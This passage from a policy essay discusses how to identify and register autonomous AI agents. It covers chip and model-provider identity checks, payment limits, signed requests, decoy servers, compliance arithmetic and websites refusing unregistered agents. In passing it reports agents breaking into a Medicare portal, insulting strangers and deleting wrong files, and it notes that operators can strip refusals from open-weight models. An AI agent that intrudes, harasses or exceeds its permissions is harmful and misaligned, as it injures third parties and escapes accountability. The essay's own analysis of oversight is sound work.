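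| Website | A signature or registration, and what the agent does on the site | Agents that look like human visitors | Lost visitors, and the work of checking |

Identity checks by cloud hosts would mostly affect customers who only want to run a website or store files. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, however small the service they were buying. A narrower rule could cover only people who rent powerful AI chips. Hadfield and colleagues include renting AI chips among the higher-risk activities for which an agent might have to give extra information. Such a rule would apply to people who need rented hardware to run a very large open-weight model, but not to owners of small websites.

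Identity checks by companies that rent out AI chips would miss operators like MJ Rathbun's, who need only a cheap computer because their agents use a commercial model that runs elsewhere. Model providers can check those customers, and some already do. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before letting them use certain advanced models through its API. Even together, the two kinds of check would miss people who run smaller models at home and people rich enough to buy their own hardware.

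Identity checks by model providers would also have made it easier to trace MJ Rathbun's operator. But an account may belong to a business that resells the model to thousands of others. In that case, the operator could be traced only if the reseller had also checked its customers' identities.

Banks and card companies already verify their customers, so payments are an easy place to add rules for agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transaction agents can make and creating procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. They warn that if the rules are too strict, agents that can't use ordinary payments may turn to cryptocurrency, which has no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a transaction. They consider identity checks across the wider economy onerous and hard to apply evenly.

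They propose instead that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human tells them to use it. This would prevent some unintended spending by agents that rely on commercial models. It wouldn't stop a determined operator, who can give the instruction or modify an open-weight model so it no longer refuses.

Websites need an identity check that is hard to fake. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes automated scanners that use the names of AI companies' crawlers while looking for files that often contain passwords. Signed requests would expose the impersonation, but a scanner could stop using a famous name and still look for the same files.

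How much intermediaries can do depends on the harm. An agent needs a site's permission to post on GitHub or buy from a shop, so the site can stop it by refusing. Requiring sites to turn away unregistered visitors adds very little protection against an agent that breaks in, as the agent in the Medicare portal didn't need an account. For intrusions, the site's owner can improve its security, but only businesses that supply the attacker, such as cloud hosts and model providers, can refuse it service.

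### Finding a transmitter and finding an agent

A radio operator who leaves out the call sign is harder to find, but others can still trace any transmission to its antenna. A searcher turns a directional antenna until the signal is strongest, then draws a line on a map in that direction. A second reading from another place gives another line, and the transmitter is near the point where they cross. The searcher then moves closer and repeats the process. Amateurs do this for sport in contests called fox hunts, so many of them have the necessary equipment and skill.

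An agent's message carries an internet address, which shows only where the message last came from. That may be a rented server in a country the operator has never visited. Public records usually name the company that manages the address, but only that company's files can connect the address to a customer.

Operators can be hard to identify even when they aren't hiding. Pogorelec reports that Censys found about 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet in early 2026. Around 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where registration records identify the carrier, not whoever runs the equipment. The owners would presumably want to know about the danger, but people trying to warn them can't easily find them. Someone with a complaint about an agent on a home connection would have much the same trouble finding its operator.

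Investigators can trace an agent further with the carrier's help, but each company along the route may require a court order, possibly from a court in its own country. With radio, they can locate a transmitter by direction finding without anyone's permission, and this can take less than an hour.

Decoy servers are probably the closest internet equivalent to listening for a radio signal. They have no real users, so anything that contacts them is worth investigating. Between November 9 and 23, Shadowserver's decoys received traffic from more than 80 addresses that were running AI attack programs. Like an ordinary internet address, such a record identifies only a machine, and someone else still has to find its operator.

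Regulators can also control radio equipment before anyone buys it, as the FCC does with CB sets and add-on amplifiers. This works reasonably well because transmitters are physical goods. A manufacturer can build in a power limit, an inspector can test a sample and customs officers can stop a shipment.

An agency could certify a version of OpenClaw in the same way, but anyone can alter their own copy afterwards, and the certificate wouldn't apply to the altered copy. Identifying agents is also difficult because many copies of a model can run at once. Otsuka and colleagues explain that nobody can therefore guarantee that an identity belongs to only one copy without tying it to particular hardware. An operator could keep the agent's signing key in a chip that never releases it. This would make the key harder to steal or share, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running an agent with no key.

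AI chips are the best candidate for the kind of control governments have over radios, because the chips are physical and expensive. Controls on chips would mainly affect people running very large models and would do little to stop agents on ordinary laptops from insulting strangers or deleting the wrong files.

### What partial compliance would achieve

Supporters of registration can argue that it doesn't have to reach everyone. If most honest operators register, unidentified agents will stand out, and websites can treat them with more suspicion. How well this works depends on how many honest operators register and whether websites can tell agents from people.

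Suppose that 980 honest agents, 20 malicious agents and 1,000 humans visit a website in a day, and that none of the malicious agents register. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Honest agents registered | Malicious share of unregistered agents | Malicious share of all unidentified visitors, including people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 1.9% |

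If the site can reliably tell agents from people, registration is informative once nearly everybody complies. At 90% compliance, about five out of six unregistered agents are harmless, so blocking them all would mostly punish people who hadn't yet registered. At 99%, most unregistered agents are malicious, and blocking them makes much more sense.

If a site can't tell agents from people, registration hardly helps. Even with 99% compliance, fewer than one in 50 unidentified visitors is malicious, because nearly all the rest are human. An operator who wants to avoid notice also has a reason to make an agent look like a person. The benefit of registration therefore depends heavily on the ability to detect agents, which a register doesn't provide.

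In practice the site would also see what visitors do. An unidentified visitor that reads three pages is no concern, while any visitor that opens 200 accounts in an hour deserves attention, even if it is registered. Missing identification is a useful warning sign among several, but it shouldn't be enough by itself for a penalty. Malicious operators may also register under false names, which would make the figures in the table worse.

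Even if partial compliance doesn't help spot criminals, it lets counterparties contact the honest operators who have registered when their agents malfunction. But compliance can collapse, as it did with citizens band radio, and people are less likely to register if they see others ignoring the rule without consequences.

### Refusing unidentified agents

Websites could make registration nearly compulsory, without any police work, by refusing all unidentified agents by default. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI companies' crawlers by default on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to let them in. If Cloudflare introduced a similar setting for agents, it could shut out most hobbyists within months without a vote by any legislature.

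The companies that set such defaults would then help decide who may run an agent, and some of them sell agents too. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity called this bullying and argued that an agent should have the same access as the user it works for. Amazon has a fair point that a shop should know when software is placing an order. But Amazon also offers its own AI shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that a rival's agent might skip, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to refuse access.

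If a small operator like Ruth runs OpenClaw on her office computer, she may have to prove who she is to several registries and then persuade each supplier to accept those registries on its website. If she subscribes to a large company's agent instead, the company's staff will already have done this. She might well switch, even if her own agent was cheaper and had never caused trouble. Large agent companies would therefore gain customers from the rule, and it would cost them little.

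Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" as a risk of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for identifying agents, where agents with recognised credentials would get full service and the rest would get a poor version or none. The AI AGENT Act would limit the largest platforms' power to refuse agents, but only registered ones, so Ruth would have to give up her anonymity to be protected. Smaller sites could still turn her away even if she registered.

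Default refusal would also affect people who have no agent. If a site with a million human visits a month mistook 1% of them for agents, it would turn away 10,000 visits. Some of those visits would be from people with disabilities who use software to fill in forms or read pages aloud. A site could let visitors prove that they are human, but a reliable proof may involve an ID or a phone number, which would extend identity checks to the whole public.

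In one such dispute, in the comments under Shambaugh's post, a reader complained that AI agents were advertising their code there. A man who had promoted his project replied that nobody had proof he was an agent, and called the accusation defamatory. He said that AI had written the comment and most of the code, but that the project's records showed a human was behind them. Another reader answered that his reply was obviously AI-generated too. Under the definition used here, a rule against unidentified agents wouldn't require him to have an identifier if he had read the text and posted it himself, but the people running a website couldn't tell that from the words alone.

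Websites could take a milder approach by letting unidentified agents read public pages at a modest speed, but asking for an identifier before an agent opens an account, publishes something or contacts a stranger. The dissident's agent could still gather news, and the matplotlib maintainers could still decline code from an agent whose operator they couldn't reach. A site would have to enforce the speed limit on everyone, but that is easier than determining which visitors are human.

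Projects could also ask for money instead of a name. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging AI agents $100 in Bitcoin for each submission, and expected this to deter many operators. Another worried that an agent might extort the fee from somebody. A smaller deposit, refunded if the submission was made in good faith, would be easier on students and other hobbyists. Operators could stay anonymous, and forfeited deposits would compensate volunteers for wasted time. But a $100 fee wouldn't have given Shambaugh an explanation, and an operator with enough money could pay it and continue to be a nuisance.
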